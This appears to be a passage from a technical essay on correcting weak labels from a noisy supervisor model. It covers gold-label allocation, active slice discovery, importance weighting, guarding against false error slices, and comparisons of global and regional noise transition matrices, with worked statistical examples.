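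A short pilot bases the allocation of gold labels on noisy estimates, while a long one leaves little of the budget to spend on the improved allocation. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) compares a single pilot, after which the allocation stays fixed, with policies that update it after every label. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by pulling the allocation learned from a pilot towards one based on the automatic scores. Compared with using the scores alone, this lowered the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight comparisons on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Learning the allocation is therefore not reliably worth an extra round of annotation.

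*Active slice discovery* instead uses the rounds to learn which examples belong to a suspected slice. An annotator confirms whether a chosen example belongs, and a classifier learns from the answer and chooses the next example. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* tests this on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, using slices that people had defined in advance. Some slices were based on identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, and others on readers' reactions, such as "disagree".

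The experiments compared two representations of each comment: the second-to-last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and sparse features from an autoencoder trained on its last layer. The classifier trained on each was either a small neural network or a linear model. The experiments also compared ways of choosing the next example. Choosing the example the slice classifier was least certain about worked best, clearly better than the baseline of random choice.

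The headline result is that 2 per cent of the slice labels were enough to match the accuracy of training on all of them. It comes from the "disagree" slice, where the neural network on the ordinary embeddings reached 85.8 per cent accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels. The other combinations on that slice needed more labels and did worse:

| Representation | Slice classifier | Best accuracy | Slice labels used |
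|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Embeddings | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse features | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The neural network also needed careful tuning, which requires labelled data. A project with one chance to collect labels would probably get results closer to those in the lower rows. Identity slices were easier, and a few hundred labels were enough to identify them accurately, probably because the messages in each slice share vocabulary. Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier finds a rare slice. If a tenth of messages are sarcastic, a classifier that never predicts sarcasm is right 90 per cent of the time.

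These labels record slice membership, and the method assumes that the true label of every example is already known. For the customer messages, the annotator would answer "is this sarcastic?" rather than "is this a complaint?". This is a sensible way to find the 10,000 sarcastic complaints in the pool once someone suspects that sarcasm is the problem, but the team would still need gold labels from inside the slice to learn what errors the supervisor makes there.

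People can also correct labels as they review them, and choosing which items to review can greatly reduce the number they need to check. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked 275 items from FOLIO, a dataset that pairs English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found that 42.5 per cent of the translations were wrong. They asked language models to judge each translation and had people review those the models rejected. The dataset reached 90 per cent accuracy after people had reviewed fewer than 20 per cent of the items, whereas unguided review would have needed more than 76 per cent.

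The comparison overstates the benefit of choosing which items to review. Reviewing 20 per cent of a dataset that starts at 57.5 per cent accuracy can raise it to at most 77.5 per cent, so the rest of the gain must come from the models' own corrected translations, which the method also uses. Using these was safe because the models rarely rejected good translations (about 3 per cent for Gemma). A model with supervisor C's blind spot would approve C's mistakes, so the reviewers would never see them.

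### Weighting labels that were not drawn at random

Any method that concentrates gold labels where errors are likely produces a gold set that overstates the supervisor's error rate. Suppose a team collects 50 gold labels from cluster A and 50 from cluster B. About 31 of the 100 weak labels will be wrong, although the supervisor's true error rate is 15.5 per cent. Weighting each cluster's error rate by its share of the pool corrects this.

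The same problem can arise inside a cluster, where it is easier to overlook. Suppose the team suspects B's 1-labels as much as its 0-labels and collects 50 gold labels for each. It will find about 33 class 1 inputs among those labelled 0 and 45 among those labelled 1, for an estimated miss rate of 42 per cent when the true rate is 80. The estimate is too low because half of the sample has the label 1, compared with only 310 of B's 2,000 inputs.

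The remedy is to count each gold input in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Each 0-label had a chance of 50 in 1,690, so it stands for 33.8 inputs, and each 1-label stands for 6.2. The weighted counts are about 1,120 missed class 1 inputs and 280 correctly labelled ones, which gives a miss rate of 80 per cent. In general, if π_i is the chance that input i gets a gold label, ξ_i is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise, and e_i is its error indicator, the error rate of N inputs is estimated by

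$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,e_i$$

Since ξ_i equals 1 with probability π_i, each input contributes e_i on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any nonzero probabilities. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) combines these weights with Neyman's rule for single inputs, where the ideal chance of selecting an input is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance.

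Sampling that depends on earlier gold labels adds a further bias. Suppose the team labels ten random inputs from a cluster with a 10 per cent error rate, labels ten more only if it finds an error, and averages all the labels. The chance of finding no errors in the first ten is 35 per cent. In those cases the estimate stays at zero, but when the first estimate is unusually high, the second batch tends to lower it. The estimate therefore averages 8.3 per cent instead of 10, even though every batch was a random sample of the cluster.

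Weights cannot correct this if a clean first batch rules out a second. If the team instead collects a second batch with a 20 per cent chance after a clean start, it can count that batch's error rate five times when it occurs and zero when it doesn't. The second batch then contributes 10 per cent on average, as the first does, so the mean of the two also averages 10 per cent. The estimate is noisier, because a few heavily weighted batches can change it a lot. One of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested limits the weights by mixing 10 per cent random selection into its targeted sampling. The best strategy for active slice discovery always chooses the least certain example, which gives most inputs no chance of selection. Its labels can train a slice classifier but can't by themselves estimate the slice's error rate.

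In Liu and colleagues' tests on question answering, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time when they used pilot labels both to choose the allocation and to compute the result, without adjusting for this double use. A team that doesn't want to track selection probabilities can set aside a random part of the gold set before the first round and use only that part to measure error rates and test the final student.

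## False slices, and errors that form no slice

Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20 per cent of every kind of input, so there is no slice to find. A team forms 20 clusters and has ten gold labels in each. The chance of five or more errors among the ten labels in any one cluster is 3.3 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the 20 clusters looks this bad is

$$1-(1-0.033)^{20} \approx 0.49$$

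About half of such projects will find a cluster in which at least half of the checked labels are wrong. On average, the worst of the 20 clusters will have an apparent error rate of about 45 per cent. Suppose the task has two classes and that cluster holds 5,000 pool inputs. If the team reverses the cluster's labels, it will correct about 1,000 and spoil about 4,000.

The evidence that supervisor C mislabels sarcastic complaints was much stronger. When the overall error rate is 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of 20 clusters has six or more errors in ten labels is about 0.3 per cent, but it rises to 12 per cent when the overall rate is 20 per cent.

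### Testing slices on fresh gold labels

The usual safeguard is to find suspicious slices with one part of the gold set and measure their error rates with another. A cluster that looked bad by chance will probably look ordinary in the second part. Testing several clusters raises the chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm probability, usually 5 per cent, by the number of tests.

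The table compares three rules for the example above. The last two columns give the chance of confirming a cluster whose true error rate is 50 or 80 per cent.

| Rule | Errors needed in 10 labels | Chance of any false slice | Confirms a 50% cluster | Confirms an 80% cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, all 20 clusters | 5 | 49% | 62% | 99% |
| Bonferroni, all 20 clusters | 7 | 2% | 17% | 88% |
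| Bonferroni, 10 fresh labels in each of 3 suspects | 6 | 2% | 38% | 97% |

Ten labels are enough to confirm a very bad cluster but not a moderately bad one. With 20 fresh labels in each of the three suspect clusters, confirming a cluster would take at least nine errors, and one with a 50 per cent error rate would be confirmed three times in four.

When the clusters come from the embeddings alone, the team doesn't have to split the gold set. It knows it is testing 20 clusters, so a correction for 20 tests is valid on the whole set. A second round of labeling helps because all the new labels can go to the suspect clusters.

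The split matters much more when the search uses the errors. Domino starts its components from the cells of the confusion matrix, so even with supervisor A, whose errors are random, one component would begin with only missed complaints and an error rate of 100 per cent. Correcting for the number of components doesn't fix this, because the error rates themselves are meaningless. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) reports a similar failure in comparisons between models, in which a flawed test on cross-validated data produced three "discoveries" that all disappeared under a valid test on held-out data, with p-values between 0.13 and 1.

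The held-out gold inputs must also join slices the same way pool inputs will, using only their embedding and weak label. If the true label helps decide membership, the errors will collect in the same component again and the slice will seem to pass.

### How many discovered slices survive a test

In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) measured how many discovered slices survive such a test. They trained classifiers on tables of data about people, loans and similar subjects, then searched for groups, defined by up to four attributes (such as "female and rural"), on which the classifiers did badly. They compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, drawn from separate data, and counted how often a random group did at least as badly. They corrected for the number of groups with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false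 slices among those reported and remains valid when groups overlap.

A plain search for the groups with the lowest AUC returned very small ones, averaging 22 to 29 members when the minimum was 20. Only one of the top 25 groups, five from each of five datasets, passed the test. When the search favoured larger and more balanced groups, 99 of the top 100 passed on the largest dataset and 22 to 77 on the next three. None passed on the smallest, which had 690 examples. Across the study, almost every group failed the test when the search had fewer than 2,500 examples.

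A gold set of 1,000 labels is below that threshold, but the comparison is too pessimistic for clusters. Twenty clusters require far fewer tests than every combination of four attributes, and an error rate is less noisy than an AUC in a group of 20. A group that fails the test may be real but too small to confirm. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, warns that correcting for tests of every pair of subgroups can hide differences that matter. It also warns against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results.

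Teams often don't know in advance how many slices they will examine. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) handles this with a procedure called alpha-investing. Each test uses up part of a budget of allowed false alarms, and each significant result adds to the budget, so the search can continue without a fixed number of tests. The paper also compares slices by effect size, which measures how much worse the model does inside a slice than outside it. In its experiments on census and credit card data, k-means clusters used as slices had an average effect size around zero, while slices from the paper's own search methods had effect sizes above 0.4.

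Another approach searches the whole gold set and compares the result with what the same search finds in null datasets, which have no true slices. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) judges its subgroups against a distribution built from such datasets. For weak labels, a team can make a null dataset by shuffling the weak labels among gold inputs of the same true class, which preserves the global noise matrix but removes any pattern within a class. The team then reruns the entire search on several hundred shuffled copies and records the worst slice in each. If the worst slice in the real data is no worse than most of these, the gold set gives no reason to prefer regional matrices to the global one. In the example with 20 clusters, nearly half of the shuffled copies would contain a cluster with five or more errors.

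A slice that passes may still have a lower error rate than it did in the search, because the search favours groups whose error rates are high by chance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), a paper on models that predict patients' risks, recommends re-estimating each group's gap in independent data and checking whether the pattern holds when the smallest groups are left out. A team correcting weak labels should likewise estimate the slice's matrix from the fresh labels.

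### What people conclude from discovered slices

A slice can also mislead when all of its errors are real. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10 per cent. Someone who sees those photographs will conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

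In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often people draw such wrong conclusions. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

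The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error (points) | Images matching the description, of 20 |
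|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The standard errors are probably too small, because they match what one would get by treating all the hypotheses as independent. The hypotheses were not independent, since each student wrote 12 and three students saw each group.

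The number of images that match a hypothesis measures how coherent a group looks, but it did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Its correlation with the drop in accuracy was 0.08. Hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. The three viewers all gave the same description for only 25 per cent of the slices, and each gave a different one for 30 per cent.

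The test of correctness is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers could not check every matching photograph and used CLIP to find candidates. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network's accuracy on matching images was 47 per cent with one search method and 30 per cent with another. The main findings held under all three versions of the test they tried.

### What the study means for correcting labels

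The students' main task was describing clusters, which regional correction can skip, because estimating a cluster's noise matrix or reversing its labels doesn't require a description. The zebra mistake is also avoidable, because a cluster formed from embeddings contains inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly as well as ones it mislabelled. The gold labels in the cluster therefore give its real error rate. Disagreement between viewers doesn't matter either, since the cluster is the same however they describe it.

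The study is more relevant to corrections that rely on a description, such as scoring the pool against "a complaint in the form of praise". If the description came from a group of errors, the team should collect gold labels for a new sample of all the pool messages that fit it before changing anything. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) uses a language model to collect every example that fits a given description, so users can check their hypothesis on the whole group.

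The lack of a link between coherence and correctness also affects automatic methods. In their comparison, Konforti and colleagues used the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are, to choose the number of slices for several methods. That is a reasonable way to choose clusters, but a compact, well-separated cluster need not have an unusual error rate.

Later evaluations have mostly returned to known slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses 886 cases from the Domino benchmark, each with a slice marked in advance. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that error slices have no ground truth. Konforti and colleagues still report precision-at-10, as do Zhang and colleagues in their work on GH-ESD. That score counts only the best match for each known slice, so a method could get a perfect score even if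 24 of the 25 groups it returned were spurious.

Plumb and colleagues counted false slices on SpotCheck, their benchmark of planted failures. Only 2 to 9 per cent of the groups returned by their four methods were false. But the networks were about 99 per cent accurate outside the planted regions, so there were hardly any stray errors that could form a false slice. A supervisor that is wrong on 10 or 20 per cent of ordinary inputs would make many more. On real photographs, the same methods found only 9 to 48 per cent of the planted failures, down from 43 to 88 per cent on SpotCheck, even though the researchers used a looser definition of a match. They could not count false slices on the photographs, because the networks also had natural failures that nobody had listed.

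### Random flips

Many errors form no slice. Neighbour agreement and the AUC of an error predictor, the two measurements for comparing embeddings, also help to recognise such errors. If a supervisor has 100 errors in 1,000 gold labels and they fall at random, neighbour agreement will be about 10 per cent and the AUC about 0.5. With this many errors the AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, so values up to 0.56 are compatible with chance.

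Class-level confusions can look like a slice in this test. All of supervisor B's errors are missed complaints, so an embedding that separates complaints from other messages would predict those errors with an AUC of 0.83. The team should therefore compute the AUC within each true class. Among complaints alone, it would be 0.5 for B, but 0.93 for supervisor C if the embedding separates sarcastic messages from the rest.

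A global matrix is the right correction for both A and B, and the error rate for each class on a gold set shows which of the two applies. For cases without gold labels, *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) offers a statistical test based on inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class. If the supervisor flips both classes equally often, half of these inputs will get each label. Supervisor B would label only 37.5 per cent of them as complaints.

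Random errors also leave correct labels nearby. Suppose that 20 per cent of labels are wrong at random and that an input and its ten nearest neighbours share a true class. The majority of their 11 labels is then right 98.8 per cent of the time. Low neighbour agreement among errors therefore makes them easier to repair by neighbour vote. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) found that a similar model of neighbour votes predicted accuracy very well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) uses neighbour votes to find individual wrong labels. It notes that using more neighbours makes the vote steadier, but those neighbours are less likely to share the input's class.

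### Errors along a class boundary

Clustering tends to miss some concentrations of errors. "The kettle took three weeks, is that normal?" is somewhere between a complaint and a question, and messages like it occur for every product and service. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 gold messages are borderline and the supervisor gets half of them wrong. If the embedding groups messages by subject, every cluster will contain a similar share of borderline messages and have an error rate of about 10 per cent.

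A logistic regression may miss the pattern too, even when the embedding has a direction that runs from questions to complaints. The errors lie in the middle of that direction, and the regression can only score one end higher than the other, so its AUC will be about 0.5. A score for how close a message is to the boundary would have an AUC of 0.94. The supervisor's confidence could serve as that score, since models are often less sure of borderline cases. Fitting a separate regression for each weak label can also work, because the wrong "complaint" labels will mostly be towards the question end and the wrong "not a complaint" labels towards the complaint end.

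These errors need a trust score for each label rather than a matrix for each cluster. The team can't tell from a score of 0.5 which label is right, so it can only give borderline labels less weight, drop them or have people check them.

People may also disagree about the texts that a model seems to mislabel. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with several groups of human coders who used the same instructions, and reports that the coders often disagreed with each other on the texts where a model disagreed with one of them. It proposes sending people the texts on which several language models disagree, because those are the most likely to be ambiguous.

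Xu and colleagues give a formula for how much of a model's error comes from the task itself, for labels on an ordered scale. They call a label that is one step from the reference a boundary error, and a label that is further off a conceptual one. If the model makes boundary errors at rate m and new human annotators make them at rate h, they attribute

$$\frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

to the task and the rest to the model. With m at 30 per cent and h at 15, the task accounts for 10 points and the model for 20. The formula probably understates ambiguity, since when humans and the model are both wrong 20 per cent of the time, it still blames the model for half of its errors.

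### Rare one-off failures

A good supervisor may make only a few mistakes, each for its own reason. With ten errors in 1,000 gold labels, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.09, so even an AUC of 0.65 is compatible with chance and there is little point in looking for regions. The team can read the ten errors instead. *Do It Right!* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems for clinical text, recommends such manual analysis. It treats hallucinations as a third category, besides systematic and random errors, because the model produces them regardless of what the text contains.

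If no two of the ten errors share a cause, the only correction is to relabel inputs one at a time. The pool may contain about 1,000 such errors among 100,000 labels, but a student model will usually average them out, so relabelling is worthwhile mainly where a single mistake matters, as in a test set.

### Random errors, or an embedding that can't show them

Errors with a clear cause can still look random. Suppose the supervisor reads only the first 100 words of each message, and customers who write long messages often complain at the end. Of the 1,000 gold messages, 150 are long, and 90 of those have wrong labels, compared with 10 of the 850 short ones. If the embedding model also cuts off long texts, its vectors may not reflect the message's length or the complaint at the end.

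Write z for the embedding, u for the hidden feature (long or short) and E for the error indicator. If u is independent of z, and errors depend only on u, then

$$P(E=1\mid z)=\sum_u P(E=1\mid u)\,P(u)=0.15\times 0.6+0.85\times 0.012\approx 0.10$$

The predicted error rate is 10 per cent for every embedding, the same as for random flips. In both cases, neighbour agreement is 10 per cent and the AUC is 0.5, and a larger gold set would only make those two figures more precise. Adding the recorded message length raises the AUC to 0.92.

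*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate completely when a second is added. It concludes that what counts as irreducible randomness depends on which features describe the data. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more features per example to reduce aleatoric uncertainty (apparent randomness in the labels), and more examples to reduce epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge). So an AUC of 0.5 is a reason to try other features before collecting more gold labels.

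There are several ways to tell the two explanations apart.

- Label the gold inputs again. If the errors are random flips at 10 per cent, a message that was wrong the first time will be wrong again about 10 per cent of the time. If the supervisor never reads the end of the message, it will make the same mistake nearly every time. A supervisor that always gives its top answer needs a reworded prompt or a paraphrased input for this test. Errors that recur may still be one-off failures, so recurrence alone doesn't prove that there is a slice.
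- Add everything on record about each input to the error predictor, such as its length, source, language and date, and for crowds the identity of the annotator. *Do It Right!* similarly recommends checking whether a language model's errors vary with prompt wording, input length or type of concept.
- Try an embedding from a different model, preferably one that reads the whole input and had no part in the labelling.

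If none of these reveals a pattern, a global matrix is a sensible default. A trial run of the student on the uncorrected labels can still show whether a hidden cause does any harm. If the student repeats most of the supervisor's errors on held-out gold inputs, it must have found a pattern in its inputs that the embedding didn't show. The student's early hidden states are then the next embedding to try.

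## Whether regional correction gives a better student than one matrix

In the two-cluster example, a separate matrix for cluster B raised the student's accuracy from 86 per cent to 100, but that calculation assumed the team knew every matrix exactly. Real projects have to estimate the matrices, and have less data for each regional one. Three papers compare students trained with one matrix to students trained with several, or with a different matrix for every input. All three used images and estimated every matrix without gold labels. How much the finer matrices helped depended heavily on the kind of noise.

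### Artificial noise that depends only on the class

Xia and colleagues tested their cluster matrices on noise that should give them no advantage over a single matrix. They replaced some CIFAR-10 training images with pictures of other things, such as house numbers, and gave some of the rest a random wrong label. The share of bad examples ranged from 20 to 80 per cent across 36 settings. Since the wrong labels did not depend on the image, the true matrix was the same in every cluster.

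Three cluster matrices beat one matrix in 29 of the 36 settings, but only by 0.1 points on average and never by more than 0.8. The same method often varied by half a point or more between runs. Still, splitting a dataset of this size into two or three clusters did almost no harm.

### Artificial noise that depends on the input

The best-controlled comparison is from Zhu and colleagues, who used the same neighbour-based estimator to produce either one global matrix or many local ones, and applied the same forward correction in both cases. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

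| Dataset | Wrong labels | No correction | One matrix | Local matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.7 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 76.9 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 60.3 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 57.3 | 68.8 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 41.3 | 62.3 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 25.1 | 53.0 | 49.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the local matrices added less than a point at the two lower noise levels and almost 7 points at the highest. The single matrix was unstable at that level, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs, and peer loss, a method that estimates no matrix, reached 75.2 per cent. The procedure also gave the local matrices a small advantage, because local training followed a stage of training with the global matrix, and Zhu and colleagues re-estimated the matrices at the start of each stage from the current network's features. Some of the gain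 may therefore come from better features.

On CIFAR-100, the local matrices did worse than the single matrix at every noise level. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, since their neighbourhoods supplied 2.5 images per matrix entry on CIFAR-10 but only one on CIFAR-100. Each CIFAR-100 neighbourhood also covered a fifth of the dataset, so the local matrices could not track variation in the noise very closely.

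Improving the estimate of the single matrix helped far more than making it local. On CIFAR-100, the usual forward correction, which estimates the matrix from anchor points, reached only 57.7, 42.6 and 27.4 per cent. The neighbour-based global matrix scored 11 to 26 points higher, though it also benefited from initial features supplied by a network pretrained on ImageNet.

That complicates the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared their input-level matrices with the anchor-point version. They also tested two older input-level methods: the weighted averages of *Part-dependent Label Noise* and the network that starts from each input's most probable class (the "Bayes label"). The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five noise levels from 10 to 50 per cent.

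| Dataset | No correction | One matrix | Part-dependent matrices | Bayes-label matrices | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.2 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 82.4 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6 | 64.3 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 65.7 |

Cheng and colleagues' own method beat the single matrix on all four datasets. Its lead grew with the noise on three of them, reaching 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 50 per cent noise, but shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6 on CIFAR-100. The two older methods were clearly better than the single matrix on house numbers and slightly worse on both CIFAR datasets. Cheng and colleagues may have tuned these two methods less carefully than their own, since they ran them as competitors.

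It's hard to say how much of the lead comes from the matrices, because the method also selects examples whose labels it can infer with confidence and estimates the matrices from those. The paper doesn't test a single matrix estimated from the same examples. The method also departs from the idea that similar inputs have similar matrices, since it pulls the matrices of neighbours together only if they have the same weak label and pushes them apart if the labels differ. But two neighbours with the same matrix will often get different labels by chance, so this rule treats some random variation as a real difference.

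### A recipe that suits the methods

Both papers generated their input-dependent noise with a recipe based on *Part-dependent Label Noise*. It projects each image onto random vectors and uses the result and the true class to choose the wrong label. Two nearly identical images therefore have nearly the same confusions, which is the assumption behind local matrices and smoothness penalties. The match is imperfect because the recipe uses the image itself, while the methods look for neighbours among a network's features.

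The recipe usually draws each image's chance of a wrong label at random, as Ma and colleagues did in their medical benchmark. It therefore doesn't create the problem that slice discovery is meant to solve, a region like supervisor C's sarcastic complaints where most labels are wrong. The gains in the tables are evidence that a student benefits from knowing local confusions, but they don't measure how well the student recovers from such a region.

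### Labels from people and the web

Real labels remove the problem of the recipe. Each row below gives accuracy in per cent from one paper.

| Data | Reported by | One matrix | Finer matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| VggFace-2 (faces from image search) | Xia and colleagues | 91.3 | 91.5 (three clusters) |
| MS1MV0 (faces from the web) | Xia and colleagues | 89.6 | 90.9 (three clusters) |
| CIFAR-10 with crowd labels | Zhu and colleagues | 86.8 | 85.9 (part-dependent) |
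| Clothing1M | Zhu and colleagues | 70.8 | 71.7 (part-dependent) |
| Clothing1M | Cheng and colleagues | 69.8 | 73.3 (their own method) |

The face results are the best evidence for using clusters, because Xia and colleagues changed little besides the number of matrices. On MS1MV0, which has 10 million images and many wrong labels, accuracy rose from 89.6% with one matrix to 90.4% with two and 90.9% with three. On VggFace-2, which has fewer wrong labels, the gain was only 0.2 points. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, but the MS1MV0 gain appeared on all four test sets, so it is probably real.

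The Clothing1M comparison is much weaker. The 69.8 in the last row matches what Patrini and colleagues published for forward correction years earlier, so Cheng and colleagues probably took it from that paper instead of training both students the same way. Zhu and colleagues list 70.8 for the same method on the same data. One point of the 3.5-point gap could therefore come from differences in training.

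Cheng and colleagues also added their matrices to DivideMix, a method that treats inputs whose labels are probably wrong as unlabelled. This raised accuracy from 74.7 to 74.8 per cent on Clothing1M and from 84.4 to 85.6 per cent on Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web. Without a version that adds a single matrix to DivideMix, we can't tell whether the finer matrices caused these gains.

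Zhu and colleagues' method did well on human labels, with 90.6 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 crowd labels and 73.4 on Clothing1M. But they report only one figure per dataset and don't separate the global version from the local one, so only their experiments on artificial labels show whether local correction gives a better student than global correction.

Newer methods still combine finer matrices with other techniques. In *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2024) divide each input into a part that determines its true class and a part that leads to labelling errors, and they model the errors from the second part. They also use co-teaching, in which two networks train together, mainly on low-loss examples. A fair test of their matrix would compare it with a global matrix trained with the same example selection.

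### Labels from a weaker model

None of these papers used labels from a weak model, and none compares a global matrix with slice discovery followed by correction on an equal gold budget. Other work covers parts of that experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues used a weak classifier's labels and a gold set but no regional matrices, Thapaliya and colleagues had regional error rates but avoided forward correction, and Burns and colleagues used no noise matrix.

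A direct test would give every method the same weak labels and the same gold set of, say, 1,000 inputs. One student would train with Gold Loss Correction, which uses a single matrix, one with a matrix for each discovered slice, and one on the uncorrected labels. All three would also train on the gold inputs. A fourth student should use a matrix for each of several random groups, matched in size to the slices. If it did as well as the student with the discovered slices, the location of the errors would not explain any gain over the single matrix.

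It's unclear whether gold labels would shift the image results toward regional correction or toward a single matrix. They would make the global matrix more accurate, which Gold Loss Correction shows helps a lot. They would also fix the regional matrices where the supervisor is mostly wrong, the regions that methods without gold labels handle worst.

### Frequent and rare patterns

Even a perfect regional matrix can fail if the pool contains few examples of a pattern. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses a student that memorises its training labels. Each time an input, or one of a group of near-identical inputs, appears in the pool, it gets its own weak label. If 60 per cent of those labels are "complaint", the student answers "complaint" with 60 per cent probability.

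The standard proof that loss correction works takes an average over all the labels that an input might have received. The student sees only the l labels that it did receive. Suppose there are two classes, each label is wrong with probability η, and a share s of the group's labels are right. Correction with the true matrix then has the same effect as training on a corrected share of

$$\frac{s-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

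limited to between 0 and 1. With η at 0.3, a share of 0.6 becomes 0.75 and a share of 0.4 becomes 0.25. Correction strengthens whichever label has the majority, so it helps when most of the group's labels are right and does harm when most are wrong.

Liu proves that, for η below one half, correction beats memorising the weak labels with a probability of at least

$$1-\exp\!\big(-2l(\tfrac12-\eta)^2\big)$$

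To guarantee a 95 per cent chance, this bound asks for 38 appearances when η is 0.3 and 150 when η is 0.4. A companion theorem says that correction makes the student worse with a probability that is substantial when l is small. The chance that most of a group's labels are wrong is easy to calculate directly:

| Appearances in the pool | 30% of labels wrong | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 32% |
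| 25 | 2% | 15% |
| 101 | below 0.1% | 2% |

Memorising wrong labels harms average accuracy more when the pattern is frequent. Liu's lower bound on the harm grows with the share of labels that are wrong and with l²/n², where l is the number of times the pattern appears in the training set and n is the size of the set. The most harmful errors are therefore also the easiest to correct, and the errors left after correction are mostly on rare patterns.

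Supervisor C's errors go only one way, so a matrix for the sarcastic region divides the share of "complaint" labels by 0.10, and one such label among ten is enough to recover the right answer. But if C errs independently on each message, a group of five similar complaints has a 59 per cent chance of containing no "complaint" label, and a group of ten has a 35 per cent chance. The corrected share is then 0, however accurate the matrix. If C always gives its top answer and treats similar messages alike, a group is even more likely to contain no "complaint" label.

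The size of the slice matters less than how finely the student divides it. C's 10,000 sarcastic complaints form one very frequent pattern if the student treats them alike, but 10,000 patterns that each appear once if it memorises every message separately. In the second case, correction can't change a single wrong label into a right one.

For a slice with few pool inputs, more gold labels would improve the matrix but not solve this problem. Collecting more unlabelled inputs of the same kind and having the supervisor label them would help, provided its errors vary. Relabelling is another option, because the gold set, not the local majority, decides the direction of the change. Liu also finds that label smoothing, which mixes each weak label with an even split over the classes, does better than correction when most of a group's labels are wrong, and worse when most are right. Label smoothing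 is a cautious choice for rare patterns.

The theory predicts worse results than real networks get. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so its patterns should be rarer, yet Zhu and colleagues' single matrix improved accuracy more there, by 12 to 28 points. Networks learn features that many images share, and reporting the best epoch avoids most of the memorising late in training. Liu's assumptions better match a large student trained until it fits every label.

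### Three outcomes that papers mix

"Better" can refer to the accuracy of the corrected labels, the student's average accuracy, or the student's accuracy inside the slice. Correction can change these by very different amounts. The table shows all three for the two-cluster example, assuming that the student can tell the classes apart and that the supervisor's errors are random within each cluster and class.

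| Correction | Training labels right | Student right, whole pool | Student right, cluster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or forward with one matrix | 84.5% | 86% | 30% |
| Relabelling with B's matrix | 90.0% | 94% | 70% |
| Forward with each cluster's matrix | 84.5% | 100% | 100% |

Forward correction with the cluster matrices produces the best student but changes no labels, so ranking the methods by label accuracy alone would put it below relabelling. Relabelling makes 70 per cent of the labels inside B correct, but it leaves every class 0 input there with the wrong label.

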